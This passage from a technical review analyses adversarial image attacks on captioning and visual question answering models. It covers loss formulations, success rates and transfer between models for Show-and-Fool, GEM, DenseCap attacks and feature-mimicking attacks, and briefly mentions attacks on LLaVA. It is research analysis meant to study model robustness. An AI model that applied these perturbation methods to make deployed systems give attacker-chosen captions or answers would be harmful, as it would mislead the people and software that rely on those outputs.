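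Targeting two or three keywords required slightly larger perturbations than targeting a complete sentence, even though keyword targets allow more possible captions. This is probably because a complete sentence specifies the position of every word, while a keyword attack must also find a workable sentence during optimisation.

Most failed attacks came close to their target. When an attack failed to get all three keywords into a caption, the caption still contained about 1.5 of them on average at the larger values of c. For the failed sentence attacks, raising c from 10 to 10,000 increased the l2 norm of the perturbation from 3.4 to 23.3 but barely changed the BLEU-4 score against the target sentence, which went from .415 to .417.

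Newer captioners are still vulnerable. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates approaching 100% for attacks that make LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, produce a caption the attacker chose, when the model uses its original image encoder.

### Fixing some words and leaving others free

The keyword attack cannot choose where a word appears. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, fix words at particular positions and leave the other positions free, as in "A man ___ a horse in a ___". The probability of such a partial caption is a sum over every way of filling the blanks:

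P(fixed words | x + δ) = Σ over fillings of P(fixed words, filling | x + δ)

The attack raises the logarithm of this probability while penalising the perturbation by λ‖δ‖₂². The full sum has far too many terms to compute, so Xu, Wu and colleagues propose two alternatives. Generalised expectation maximisation (GEM) alternates between estimating the three most likely words for each blank and changing the picture to favour the resulting sentences. A structural support vector machine (SVM) fills the blanks with likely words, then tries to make that sentence more probable than its strongest competitor.

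The experiments used 1,000 MSCOCO images with five target captions each. The captioners attacked were Show and Tell; Show, Attend and Tell; and SCST, which was trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of attacks that produced every fixed word in its required position, with results for GEM first and the SVM second.

| Captioner and extractor | Complete caption | Three free words | One fixed word |
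|---|---|---|---|
| Show, Attend and Tell, ResNet-101 | 99.3 / 98.1 | 56.0 / 75.3 | 89.1 / 85.0 |
| SCST, ResNet-101 | 99.2 / 98.0 | 51.8 / 76.0 | 63.4 / 56.9 |
| Show and Tell, Inception-v3 | 44.0 / 49.2 | 34.1 / 39.8 | 46.1 / 28.7 |
| Show and Tell, ResNet-101 | 34.3 / 36.6 | 19.6 / 19.1 | 38.2 / 30.8 |

Show and Tell was much harder to control than the other two captioners even with the same ResNet-101 design, so the decoder clearly matters. Xu, Wu and colleagues point out that the other two receive the image features at every word, while Show and Tell receives them only at the start. In Show and Tell, the attacker's influence has to pass through all the preceding words to reach a late one, and the success rate fell at later positions.

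The 44% and 49% for complete captions are well below the 95.8% that Chen and colleagues reported. Much of the gap is probably because Chen and colleagues adjusted c for each picture, whereas Xu, Wu and colleagues used one fixed trade-off for all of them. When Xu, Wu and colleagues ran both groups' methods on the same copy of Show and Tell with a fixed trade-off, Show-and-Fool's margin loss succeeded in 65.9% of cases, GEM in 71.3% and the SVM in 50.0%. GEM's perturbations were also larger than Show-and-Fool's, with a mean l2 norm of 2.35 against 1.74, and Xu, Wu and colleagues don't claim that the comparison shows which method is better.

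They also object that Chen's derivation treats the normalising term of the softmax as a constant, although it changes with the picture. The objection is fair for a simpler loss that only raises the target words' scores and that succeeded in 52.3% of cases. It doesn't undermine the margin loss, which subtracts one word's score from another's at the same position, because both words have the same normalising term and it cancels.

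### Transfer between captioners

Chen and colleagues next took adversarial images that had made Show and Tell produce the exact target caption and tested them on a version of Show, Attend and Tell. Both captioners used Inception-v3 as their feature extractor and were trained on MSCOCO, but fine-tuning had given the extractors different weights, and the captioners took features from different layers.

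Two captioners often describe the same clean picture in different words, so Chen and colleagues measured the overlap between captions instead of requiring exact matches. On clean pictures, the two models' captions had a BLEU-4 of .352 with each other, which is roughly the score to expect from perfect transfer. The table shows the BLEU-4 of Show, Attend and Tell's captions for some of the transferred pictures. The original caption is the one that model gave to the clean picture.

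| ε | c | Mean l2 norm | BLEU-4 with original caption | BLEU-4 with target caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.27 | .203 | .109 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.47 | .077 | .198 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10.95 | .068 | .240 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 21.78 | .066 | .245 |

Chen and colleagues call the attack highly transferable because, at the strongest setting, the overlap with the target (.245) comes close to the clean agreement between the models (.352). Whether these are close depends on how much unrelated captions overlap. The .066 overlap with the original captions in the last row gives an estimate, since by then the new captions have little to do with the original scenes. The overlap with the target is about 63% of the way from .066 to .352. METEOR gives almost the same result, with .110 for the original caption, .232 for the target and .300 for clean agreement.

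The transfer was substantial but incomplete. In one of the better examples, the target caption "a black cat laying on top of a suitcase" became "a black and white cat sitting on a bed with a bag of luggage". The averages don't show whether the attack transferred well on most pictures and failed on the rest, or transferred partially on nearly all of them.

The strongest setting also required a perturbation about ten times as large as the one in the original attack on Show and Tell, changing a typical pixel value by more than five levels out of 255. Most of that increase was unnecessary, because a perturbation with half the l2 norm gave nearly the same overlap with the target.

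An untargeted attack, which only has to move the caption away from the original, would need an even smaller change to the image. At an l2 norm of 4.47, the overlap between the second captioner's output and the original caption was .077, almost as low as it ever went. The overlap with the target caption was still well below its maximum, which required a much larger change.

Chen and colleagues also report that their adversarial images fooled NeuralTalk2, another public captioner, at an l2 norm of 38.0. They give a BLEU-4 of .440 between "original and transferred adversarial captions", but the figure is hard to use because "original" is ambiguous. It could mean the target captions on Show and Tell, which would indicate strong transfer, or the captions of the clean images, which would mean the attack mostly failed. The first reading fits their conclusion better.

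Xu, Wu and colleagues, by contrast, called the transferability poor. In the supplement to their paper, they transferred complete-caption attacks between SCST, Show and Tell, and Show, Attend and Tell, and found exact matches in only 0 to 2.3% of cases. The highest rate was from Show, Attend and Tell to SCST, which both use ResNet-101, but the rate in the other direction was at most 0.2%.

The scoring accounts for part of the disagreement, because exact matching rejects captions that describe the target scene in other words. But few individual words transferred either. In most of these tests, only about 18% of the predicted words matched the target in the same position, which is about two words in a ten-word caption, and one of them would often be the opening "A".

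The attacks also differed. For transfer, Chen and colleagues used a margin ε of up to 10, which puts the target words far ahead of competing words, and allowed large perturbations. Xu, Wu and colleagues used smaller perturbations and didn't adapt their attacks for transfer. The two sets of results are compatible if a chosen scene transfers only when the attack is much stronger than it needs to be to fool the first captioner. "Highly transferable" is too strong a description of such limited transfer, especially since the clearest evidence comes from two captioners with the same extractor design and training pictures.

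### From the classifier to the caption

All of these attacks use a captioner to compute the perturbation. Chen and colleagues also tested perturbations computed with only the classifier. Their test was an early direct measurement of how well classifier attacks transfer to a captioner.

They selected 800 ImageNet pictures that Inception-v3 classified correctly and gave each a random wrong label as its target. The original and target labels each had to share at least one word with Show and Tell's vocabulary. They then ran two targeted attacks on the classifier. One was the iterative gradient attack, with a generous limit of 0.3 on the change to any pixel value. The other was the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimises the l2 norm of the change together with a margin loss like the one in Show-and-Fool. Both attacks made the classifier output the target label for every picture.

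Chen and colleagues gave the same pictures to Show and Tell and counted a caption as a match if it contained any word from the target label or from the broader categories up to five levels above it. If the target was broccoli, "vegetable" and "food" also counted.

| Perturbation computed on | Attack | Success on the classifier | Target word in the caption | Mean l2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 22.4% | 2.870 |
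| Classifier | Iterative gradient | 100% | 34.5% | 15.596 |
| Captioner | Show-and-Fool, one keyword | not tested | 97.1% | 1.589 |

The Carlini-Wagner perturbations seem to have moved the features in a direction that mattered much more to the classifier than to the captioner. Their size doesn't explain the difference, because they were larger on average than those of the one-keyword attack, which nearly always succeeded, although it used MSCOCO pictures and different targets. Chen and colleagues also set the Carlini-Wagner attack to continue until the target label led by a margin of 10, so it didn't stop just past the classifier's boundary.

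The exact percentages are harder to interpret because the list of accepted words was very broad. The categories above broccoli include "green goods" and "garden truck", and Chen and colleagues appear to have counted each word in these names separately, so a caption that mentioned a truck might have counted as a match. They don't report how often captions of the unaltered pictures contained an accepted word by chance. If this was common, the true carry-over was lower than 22.4% and 34.5%.

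Chen and colleagues also didn't measure how often Show and Tell names the labelled object, or a broader category, in clean pictures from the target classes. The model was trained to describe MSCOCO scenes, so it may not mention the object even in an ordinary ImageNet picture. If it does so in only 70% of the clean pictures, then 70% is roughly the best that a perfect imitation of those classes could achieve, and a result of 34.5% would be about half of what was possible.

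The test also measured only targeted attacks. If an attacker wanted the classifier to label a picture of a dog as broccoli, and the captioner described a cat, the test counted a failure even though the caption was wrong. Many captions could therefore have been wrong despite the low success rates. The code that Chen and colleagues released can run untargeted caption attacks, but their paper gives no results for them, and the code records every such attempt as a failure.

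Xu, Wu and colleagues argue that counting successful untargeted attacks on captions makes no sense. In their two examples, which used gradients from the captioner, the attack produced ungrammatical sentences. They also note that many meaningless sentences lie close to every meaningful one. This is a reasonable objection to treating any changed caption as a wrong description. But someone who relies on the caption is no better off with nonsense than with a fluent mistake, so the success rate would still be useful if people checked whether the new captions were wrong.

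The largest difficulty is that the classifier and the captioner probably had different extractor weights. Chen and colleagues refer to Inception-v3 as Show and Tell's network, which is correct for the architecture, but the public version's extractor was fine-tuned, as Chris Shallue of Google Brain explained in *Show and Tell: image captioning open sourced in TensorFlow* (2016). Chen and colleagues also mention fine-tuning when they explain why their two captioners have different weights.

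The attack could therefore have lost its effect in either the fine-tuned extractor or the caption decoder. The extractor may have turned the altered picture into features the attacker didn't intend, or the features may have arrived largely intact and the decoder may have used them differently from the classifier's last layer. Running the same pictures through a captioner with a frozen Inception-v3 would have distinguished between these explanations. Without that test, the 22.4% and 34.5% figures are weak evidence about a system that uses the public weights unchanged.

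In *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) attribute the low success of attacks on the classifier's label to the choice of layer. They report much higher success when the attacker imitates another picture's internal features instead. The difference between the two attacks on the classifier is also consistent with the attack's goal being important. The Carlini-Wagner attack had a success rate of 22.4%, and the iterative gradient attack reached 34.5% but needed a perturbation with more than five times the l2 norm. Using a larger perturbation to change the label was therefore an inefficient way to change the caption.

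A smaller experiment by Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018) weakly supports the same conclusion. In *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, they altered pictures to fool ImageNet classifiers and gave them to a Show and Tell captioner built on VGG16. They conclude that the attacks don't fool the captioner, but they show only two examples and give no success rate. In one, the caption changed from "a man flying through the air while riding a snowboard" to "a person jumping a snow board in the air", which clearly describes the same scene. In the other, it changed from a baseball player throwing a ball to one swinging a bat. Gurbaxani and Mishra call the captions identical, but the two baseball captions describe different actions, so at least one is probably wrong.

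## 2017 and 2018: attention, region proposals and modular networks under attack

Many captioning and question answering systems select part of a picture before they produce a word or an answer. *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) showed that such systems can still be fooled. Some researchers had hoped that selecting a region would make them harder to attack, because a perturbation that fools a network on the whole picture might fail on one part of it. Xu, Chen and colleagues tested a dense captioner and two visual question answering models. With full access to each system, they could make it produce a chosen caption or answer for nearly every picture, as long as the answer suited the question. Their altered pictures also transferred well between the two question answering models, which have very different heads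 but use the same ResNet-152 features.

### Why selecting a region might help

The hope had some experimental support. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) searched for the smallest perturbations that pushed the correct category out of an ImageNet classifier's top five. They then cropped the altered pictures, resized the crops and classified them again. VGG's top-five accuracy was 85.4% on clean pictures and 0.6% on altered ones. Accuracy on the altered pictures recovered to 81.6% when they selected the crops using a saliency model, which predicts where people look.

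Luo and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's training. The training images showed objects in many positions and sizes, so the classifier still recognises a dog after cropping. It did not learn the same tolerance for changes to the perturbation, which stops working once cropping shifts and stretches it.

The defence worked against minimal perturbations, but ones about five to eight times larger survived the crop. Nobody had tried to mislead the saliency model either. When Luo and colleagues computed the perturbation on the cropped object itself, VGG's accuracy on the crop fell to 3.1%. They argued that a defender could switch to a different crop, and a small random shift restored accuracy to 81.5%, but an attacker could prepare for several crops at once. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) noted that the method had not yet been shown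 to work against more powerful attacks.

Xu, Chen and colleagues started from the dispute over stop signs, in which signs made to fool classifiers had failed against detectors. They asked whether other kinds of localisation, or a question supplied with the image, would protect a system.

Luo and colleagues' defence cropped the picture before passing it to the classifier, which shifted and stretched the perturbation and so spoiled it. The three systems that Xu, Chen and colleagues attacked run the feature extractor on the whole picture and then select among its features, so the perturbation reaches the extractor in the same position and at the same size as when the attacker computed it.

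### Keeping the boxes and replacing the captions

Johnson, Karpathy and Fei-Fei (2015) presented DenseCap, a model that draws boxes around many regions of a picture and writes a short caption for each. Its feature extractor is a VGG16 that starts from ImageNet weights. They fine-tuned all of it except the four lowest convolutional layers, which Ren and colleagues also kept fixed in Faster R-CNN.

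DenseCap proposes regions much as Faster R-CNN does, but with 12 reference boxes at each position instead of nine. For each box it keeps, it interpolates a small grid of features from the feature map and compresses the grid to 4096 numbers. An LSTM receives these numbers once, before the first word. Johnson and colleagues chose interpolation because it has a usable gradient with respect to the edges of the box, which let them train the whole model at once. This gradient also lets an attacker compute how changing the picture would affect the boxes and captions together.

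DenseCap's training loss has five terms. Two measure its confidence in the boxes, two measure the position of the boxes, and the last measures the words of the captions. Xu, Chen and colleagues reused this loss with false training data. They kept the correct boxes R₁, R₂ and so on, but paired every one with the same target caption C, and then changed the picture x′ instead of the network's weights:

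minimise  box terms(x′; R₁, R₂, …) + caption term(x′; C in every box) + λ · d(x′, x)

Here d is the distance from the original picture x. Moving a box away from the real object raises the box terms, so the attack has to change the captions while leaving the boxes in place.

For the first test, they paired five target captions with 1,000 random pictures from Visual Genome, the dataset on which Johnson and colleagues had trained DenseCap. The attack failed on 17 of the 5,000 pairs, and in all 17 the target was "white clouds in blue sky". A second test paired 1,000 captions with five pictures, and the attack succeeded on 97.24% of the pairs. That rate implies 138 failures, although the paper's appendix gives 148. A third test paired 100 pictures that DenseCap had captioned correctly with unrelated captions chosen by hand, and the attack failed once.

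These rates depend on a lenient definition of success. Xu, Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of DenseCap's five most confident captions had a METEOR score above 0.15 against the target. Johnson and colleagues had evaluated DenseCap with METEOR thresholds from 0 to 0.25, so 0.15 is a moderate requirement for one caption, but a picture could pass even if the other four had nothing to do with the target. For example, the target "this is an outside scene" produced "a scene outside", followed by "picture taken during the day" and "a train is on the tracks". Some targets are also so general that a clean picture might occasionally pass by chance, and Xu, Chen and colleagues give no rate for clean pictures.

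The stricter scores are lower but still show a great deal of control. For three of the five target captions in the first test, DenseCap's most confident caption matched the target word for word in more than half of the pictures. For all five, an average of at least 30% of the top captions were exact matches, whether Xu, Chen and colleagues counted only the most confident caption or up to the top five.

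The attacks changed DenseCap's captions but seem to have left its boxes in place. In one picture, DenseCap still drew boxes around the plates on a table but captioned them "a window on a building". In another, versions of the picture made with four different target captions all had a top box around the same tree, each captioned differently. Xu, Chen and colleagues give examples of this but don't measure how far the boxes moved.

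DenseCap therefore found the right regions but described them wrongly, because each caption depends on the features inside its box, which the attacker had changed. An earlier result of Luo and colleagues suggests that ignoring the background would not have helped much. In their experiments, the part of a perturbation that lay on the object damaged the classifier nearly as much as the whole perturbation, while the part on the background did far less damage.

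### Two question answering models

The other two systems answer questions about a picture. One is MCB, which won the 2016 Visual Question Answering (VQA) challenge. Fukui, Park and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling for Visual Question Answering and Visual Grounding*. Its image features come from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet and keep their spatial grid. An LSTM turns the question into a vector of 2048 numbers.

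MCB combines the question with the image features at each grid position by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. Connecting all those products to 3,000 possible answers would take about 12.5 billion weights, so Fukui and colleagues compress the products to 16,000 numbers with a fixed random projection. Two small layers then compute an attention map from the result. MCB uses this map to take a weighted average of the image features, combines the average with the question again, and scores the 3,000 answers. Attention raised its accuracy on the VQA test questions from 59.8% to 62.5%.

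The other model, N2NMN, builds a different network for each question. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, trained a set of small modules that pass attention maps to one another, and a recurrent network that reads the question and decides how to connect them. For "What object is next to the table?", the layout might be:

describe( relocate( find() ) )

The "find" module produces an attention map, here perhaps over the table. "Relocate" turns it into a new map over a neighbouring area, and "describe" converts the features there into scores for the possible answers. With the same ResNet-152 features, N2NMN scored 64.9% on the VQA test questions and MCB 64.7%.

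A network that changes with every question may not be the buffer against attacks that Xu, Chen and colleagues thought it might be. The layout depends on the question alone, so an attack on the image can't change it, and an attacker who knows the question also knows which network will answer it. The attack doesn't need to change the layout, because that network is an ordinary one, with gradients that run from the answer back to the pixels.

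### Pushing towards an answer within a fixed distance

The Carlini-Wagner attack, like Show-and-Fool, keeps trying to shrink the perturbation while it works towards the target. Xu, Chen and colleagues instead set a bound and let the attack use all the room inside it. If p is the probability that the model gives an answer for the altered picture, their loss has three terms:

loss = −log p(target) + λ₁ · [ log K + log p(current answer) ] + λ₂ · max(0, d − B + ε)

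Minimising the first term raises the probability of the target answer. Minimising the second lowers the probability of the model's current answer, and this term disappears once that answer is the target. The top answer has a probability of at least 1/K, where K is the number of possible answers, so adding log K keeps the second term from going below zero without changing the gradient. With λ₁ = 1, the first two terms together measure how far the target trails the current answer, much like the margin loss in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

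In the third term, d is the root-mean-square change in the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 255. Xu, Chen and colleagues set the bound B to 20, ε to 2 and λ₂ to 10. The term therefore adds nothing to the loss until d exceeds 18, after which the loss rises steeply.

They also prove that this penalty can enforce the bound. Any picture more than 20 levels away has a penalty of at least λ₂ε = 20. The original picture has no distance penalty, so its loss is at most −log p(target) + log K. If this is below 20, no picture outside the bound can minimize the loss. With 3,000 answers, log K is about 8, so the guarantee holds only when the model gives the target answer a probability above roughly 6 in a million on the original picture. In practice the average change was below 10 levels, though this still allows much larger changes than the roughly half a level Show-and-Fool typically needed.

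The attack starts from the picture plus random noise and runs for 50 to 1,000 steps. Xu, Chen and colleagues repeated it from several starting points and kept the best result. The table shows how often the model output the exact target answer.

| Questions and target answers | Cases per model | MCB | N2NMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand: plausible but wrong for the picture | 100 | 100% | 100% |
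| 6,000 pairs from the VQA data, on five pictures | 30,000 | 94.67 to 95.15% | 94.25 to 96.15% |
| Ten pairs from the VQA data, on 5,000 pictures | 50,000 | 100% for nine pairs, 0% for one | 100% for nine pairs, 0% for one |
| Answers of the wrong type for the question | 500 | 7.8% | 4.6% |

The ranges in the second row are for the five pictures. Half of the 6,000 pairs used very common questions and answers, and the rest used rare ones.

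The first row is the best evidence of real harm. Both models had answered all 100 questions correctly on the clean pictures, and after the attack both gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen every time. In the next two rows, Xu, Chen and colleagues paired pictures and questions at random, so a model might be asked who manufactured a plane in a picture without one. These tests measure how far the attacker can control the answer, not how often an attack spoils a correct one.

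Xu, Chen and colleagues say their attack significantly outperforms the Carlini-Wagner attack. The success rates differ by less than one percentage point for every picture in the second row, and both attacks reached 100% on the hand-picked cases. The advantage is in the model's confidence. On the hand-picked cases, the new attack nearly always gave the target answer a probability above 0.7, while the Carlini-Wagner attack often produced lower probabilities. This is roughly what one would expect from an attack that doesn't optimize for a smaller perturbation.

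They also call N2NMN somewhat more robust than MCB, again because the target answers had lower probabilities. But the attack succeeded slightly more often on N2NMN for three of the five pictures, and its average success rate was 95.3% on N2NMN and 94.9% on MCB. MCB was also trained on Visual Genome as well as the VQA data, so the modules aren't the only difference between the two models. The experiments give little reason to think that a modular design protects a model.

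### Where the models looked

The attack on question answering shifted the models' attention maps, even though its loss doesn't include them. Xu, Chen and colleagues compared the maps for clean and altered versions of some of the hand-picked pictures. In the clean version of one, both models focused on a stop sign. In the altered version, they focused on a nearby street sign and answered that the traffic sign was a one-way sign. In another picture, attention moved from the rails under a train to its windows, which look like those of a bus.

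It is tempting to conclude that the models gave wrong answers because they looked in the wrong place. However, the attack changed the features as well as the attention weights. Suppose the clean picture has features aᵢ with weights αᵢ, and the altered picture has features aᵢ′ with weights αᵢ′. The change in the averaged features that reach the rest of the head is:

Σᵢ αᵢ′aᵢ′ − Σᵢ αᵢaᵢ = Σᵢ (αᵢ′ − αᵢ) aᵢ + Σᵢ αᵢ′ (aᵢ′ − aᵢ)

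The first sum on the right is the effect of the shifted attention, and the second is the effect of the altered features in the places the model now attends to. Running the model on the altered picture with the clean picture's attention map would show how much the first sum matters. Xu, Chen and colleagues don't report this test. They conclude only that the attack can fool both the attention and the part of the model that chooses the answer, which is a fair reading of the examples.

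An attack on DenseCap can succeed without moving the selected region, so a perfectly stable attention map wouldn't have been enough to protect the other two models. Luo's saliency model had held up because nobody was attacking it. In DenseCap and the other two models, the part that selects a region and the part that describes it use the same features, and the attacker can compute gradients through both.

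An attention map can help an attacker. *Attend and Attack* (2018) uses a question answering model's attention maps to guide the perturbation. According to the survey *From text to multimodal* (2023), the attack feeds these maps into a second network, which produces the changes to the picture. Later attacks on transformers, such as *Attention Hijacking* (2026), shift attention between the picture and the text.

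### Answers that don't fit the question

The last row of the table is the main exception to these high success rates. Xu, Chen and colleagues took 100 questions beginning with "What color", "What animal", "Is", "How many" or "Where", and gave each a target answer that belonged to another type, such as a colour for a "how many" question. On five pictures this made 500 cases per model. The attack succeeded in about 7.8% of them on MCB and 4.6% on N2NMN, compared with 6.8% and 3.8% for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

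They attribute this to the language prior, a question answering model's tendency to rely on which answers usually go with a question, whatever the picture shows. A model trained on thousands of "how many" questions has learned to answer them with numbers, and a small change to the picture can't easily undo that. An ImageNet classifier has no question to limit its answers, and earlier work had found that an attacker could make one output almost any label.

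The formula for N2NMN's "describe" module suggests how this might work. If v is the attended image vector and q is the vector for the question, the scores for the answers are:

y = W₁ᵀ ( W₂v ⊙ W₃q )

The symbol ⊙ means the module multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Where the question's entry is close to zero, even a large change to the image's entry has little effect on the product. If the score for "blue" depends mainly on entries that are close to zero for a "how many" question, an attacker can barely raise it by changing the image. This mechanism is plausible, but Xu, Chen and colleagues didn't test it directly.

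Xu, Chen and colleagues asked both models, MCB and N2NMN, "What sport is this?" about 5,000 clean pictures and counted the answers. They then used each possible answer as the target of an attack on a single picture. An attack could raise any answer that the model had given at least once for the clean pictures to a probability above 0.1, and more common answers tended to reach higher probabilities. N2NMN gave fewer different answers than MCB, and many of MCB's answers had nothing to do with sport. They suggest that N2NMN depends more on the question because it builds its network from the question, which would also explain its lower target probabilities. One question and one attacked picture are weak evidence for a general rule, but the result agrees with the test of mismatched answers.

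The two pairs that failed on all 5,000 pictures are harder to explain this way. MCB never answered "playing wii" when asked why a girl was standing in the middle of a room with an object in each hand, and N2NMN never answered "japan" when asked who manufactured a plane. Both answers make sense, and each pair failed on only one of the models. Xu, Chen and colleagues observe that the pairs that fail tend to be rare in the training data, so the prior seems to reflect familiar combinations of question and answer as much as the type of answer.

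Some failures were also near misses. When the target was "to left", both models answered "left", which the exact-match rule counts as a failure.

As a defence, the language prior mostly blocks answers that a user would notice at once. Someone who asks how many people are in a room and gets the answer "blue" will suspect a fault, so an attacker who wants to deceive them would choose a wrong number instead. The prior also doesn't keep the answer correct. In one failed targeted attack, the question was "What animal is next to the man?" and the target was "partly". MCB's top answers became "yes", "middle" and "on wall", each with a probability of about 4%. An untargeted attack with this result would have succeeded.

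### Transfer through shared ResNet-152 features

All these attacks were white-box and digital, and the attacker knew the question in advance. Xu, Chen and colleagues therefore conclude only that localisation may not be a sufficient defence "at least in non-physical settings". Their results don't show how a printed sign would affect a detector.

They did run one test without access to the target model, reported in an appendix, and it bears more directly on shared extractors than the rest of their work. For the 100 hand-picked cases, they made altered pictures using one question answering model and gave them to the other. Of the pictures made on MCB, 79 also worked on N2NMN, and 60 of those made on N2NMN worked on MCB. They describe this as a test of targeted attacks, so a picture presumably counted only if the second model gave the chosen answer.

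These are high rates for targeted transfer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, had tested it between five public ImageNet classifiers (three ResNets, VGG16 and GoogLeNet). They made targeted pictures on one classifier and counted how often another gave the target label. The rate was between 0 and 4% for every pair of different classifiers, even though the perturbations averaged about 23 levels per pixel value. This included pairs of ResNets, which have similar designs but separate weights. Untargeted pictures fooled the second classifier in 61 to 95% of cases.

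Xu, Chen and colleagues credit the difference to the ResNet-152 features that both models use, which fits how the models were built. Fukui and colleagues extracted MCB's features from a pretrained ResNet-152, and Hu and colleagues say they trained N2NMN on the same features to make the comparison fair. The two systems therefore seem to share the extractor's weights as well as its design. They match more closely than the two captioners in Chen and colleagues' earlier test, which transferred adversarial images from Show and Tell to Show, Attend and Tell, because fine-tuning had given those captioners different extractor weights.

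If the weights are the same, transfer depends only on how the second head responds to the altered features. The heads of MCB and N2NMN have little in common beyond their use of attention, yet the second head gave the attacker's answer in most cases. The attack probably helped transfer by pushing the target answer to a high probability, just as the attacker in the toy example continued well past the first boundary.

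However, Xu, Chen and colleagues didn't run a control with two question answering models that have different extractors. They therefore can't separate the effect of the shared features from that of other things the models share, such as training on the VQA data and learning similar lists of answers.

The results of Liu and colleagues are the nearest substitute, but the tasks differ in a way that favours transfer between question answering models. A classifier has 999 possible wrong labels, while a question has far fewer plausible answers, and every target in the hand-picked set was plausible. For a yes-or-no question, any attack that disturbs the correct answer is likely to produce the target. Some of the 79 and 60 successes may therefore be closer to untargeted transfer, which Liu and colleagues found common even between unrelated extractors. The language prior, which made mismatched answers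 so hard to reach, could also have made these targets easier to hit.

A nearly suitable control already existed. Hu and colleagues had also trained a version of N2NMN on features from a VGG16 fine-tuned for captioning, and it reached 61.9% on the VQA test questions. Testing that version on the images made on MCB would have changed the feature extractor and almost nothing else. If the transfer had fallen from 79 to a few, the shared ResNet-152 would have been the clear explanation for the original transfer.

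Xu, Chen and colleagues also don't explain why transfer was weaker from N2NMN to MCB. With 100 pictures, each rate has a margin of error of about 8 to 10 points, so the gap between 79% and 60% probably isn't due to chance alone. Attacks on N2NMN may have given the target answer a lower initial probability, which left less room for a drop on MCB. Or MCB may give a wider range of answers to the same question, which leaves more ways to miss the target.

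The test also began with a question answering model, not the ImageNet classifier, so an attacker repeating it would need a model trained for the same task. Later attacks such as *VQAttack* (2024) use pretrained models as surrogates for question answering systems. Xu, Chen and colleagues show that a perturbation can transfer between two heads that probably use the same frozen weights. They didn't try a perturbation made with only ResNet-152, which anyone could have downloaded.

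## 2019 to 2021: captioning attacks that need only the feature extractor

The most successful attacks of 2017 and 2018 on captioners and question answering models all computed gradients through a head, either the caption decoder or the answer classifier. Chaturvedi and Garain in 2019 and Aafaq and colleagues in 2021 did not use the head. They altered a picture until the feature extractor gave it nearly the same features as a different picture, and the captioner then often gave the two pictures identical captions. But the attackers needed the exact weights of the extractor in the finished system, and the altered pictures had almost no effect on a captioner with a different extractor.

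### Mimic and Fool

Since any head must give the same output for two pictures with identical features, Mimic and Fool, the attack by Chaturvedi and Garain, searches for a picture I whose features match those of an original photograph:

minimise over I:  ‖f(I) − f(original)‖² / d

Here d is the number of features. The search starts from a blank picture and takes 1,000 gradient steps, or 2,000 for ResNet-152.

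The search finds pictures that look like noise, even though the original photograph is a perfect solution. Their structural similarity to the originals averaged less than 0.001, on a scale where identical pictures score 1. This can happen because a classifier discards spatial detail from layer to layer, so many different pictures end up with nearly the same features. Show and Tell's extractor, for example, reduces 268,203 pixel values to 2048 features.

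Mimic and Fool makes an unrecognisable picture that gets the same output as the original, whereas most attacks change the output while barely changing the picture. One patch of noise received the caption "a cat laying on top of a blanket on a bed", the same caption as the photograph it imitated. Nobody who saw the noise would believe the caption, so the danger is mainly to software that acts on captions without a person checking the pictures.

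Chaturvedi and Garain tested the attack on 1,000 random MSCOCO validation images and counted a success only when the two outputs were identical.

| Model | Extractor | Identical outputs | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show and Tell | Inception-v3, fine-tuned | 74.0% | 25 |
| Show, Attend and Tell | VGG16, fine-tuned | 81.0% | 16 |
| N2NMN | ResNet-152, frozen | 87.1% | about 146 |

When the captions differed, they were still similar, with an average METEOR score against the original caption of .320 for Show and Tell and .368 for Show, Attend and Tell. For comparison, Chen and colleagues had measured .300 between the captions two different models gave the same clean pictures. The scoring software may differ, but failed imitations seem to have been about as close to the original captions as a second model's captions would be.

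The N2NMN figure is harder to interpret. The 1,000 pictures came with 5,208 questions, and for 1,707 of them, nearly a third, N2NMN gave the same answer for a black picture as for the original, again because of the language prior. Chaturvedi and Garain sensibly excluded those questions, and the attack reproduced the original answer for 3,049 of the remaining 3,501. But a yes-or-no question stayed in the test only if the black picture had received the opposite answer, so any disturbance that flipped the answer counted as a success. They don't report a separate rate for questions with more possible answers, which would test more strictly whether the features matched.

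### One Image Many Outputs

Chaturvedi and Garain also wanted adversarial pictures that look natural. In One Image Many Outputs, the search starts from a fixed photograph, in their tests a tray of food, and looks for a change δ to it:

minimise over δ:  ‖f(start + δ) − f(original)‖² / d

For the captioners and N2NMN, they halved the step size and stopped after 300 to 500 steps instead of setting a perturbation budget, so the result still looked like the tray of food. This is much closer to an ordinary targeted attack, except that the target is another photograph instead of a sentence.

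They then ran older attacks from the same starting photograph. The last column gives the typical change to a pixel value, converted from the average signal-to-noise ratios they report. GEM and the SVM are the two methods of Xu, Wu and colleagues.

| Model | Attack | Uses the head | Success | Seconds per picture | Typical change, in levels of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show and Tell | One Image Many Outputs | No | 56.9% | 7.6 | 16 |
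| Show and Tell | Show-and-Fool | Yes | 95.1% | 178 | 0.6 |
| Show, Attend and Tell | One Image Many Outputs | No | 50.3% | 7.8 | 13 |
| Show, Attend and Tell | GEM | Yes | 77.1% | 21 | 2.4 |
| Show, Attend and Tell | SVM | Yes | 82.1% | 19 | 2.0 |
| N2NMN | One Image Many Outputs | No | 72.8% | 36.5 | 11 |
| N2NMN | Xu, Chen and colleagues | Yes | 100% | 8.8 per question | 5 |

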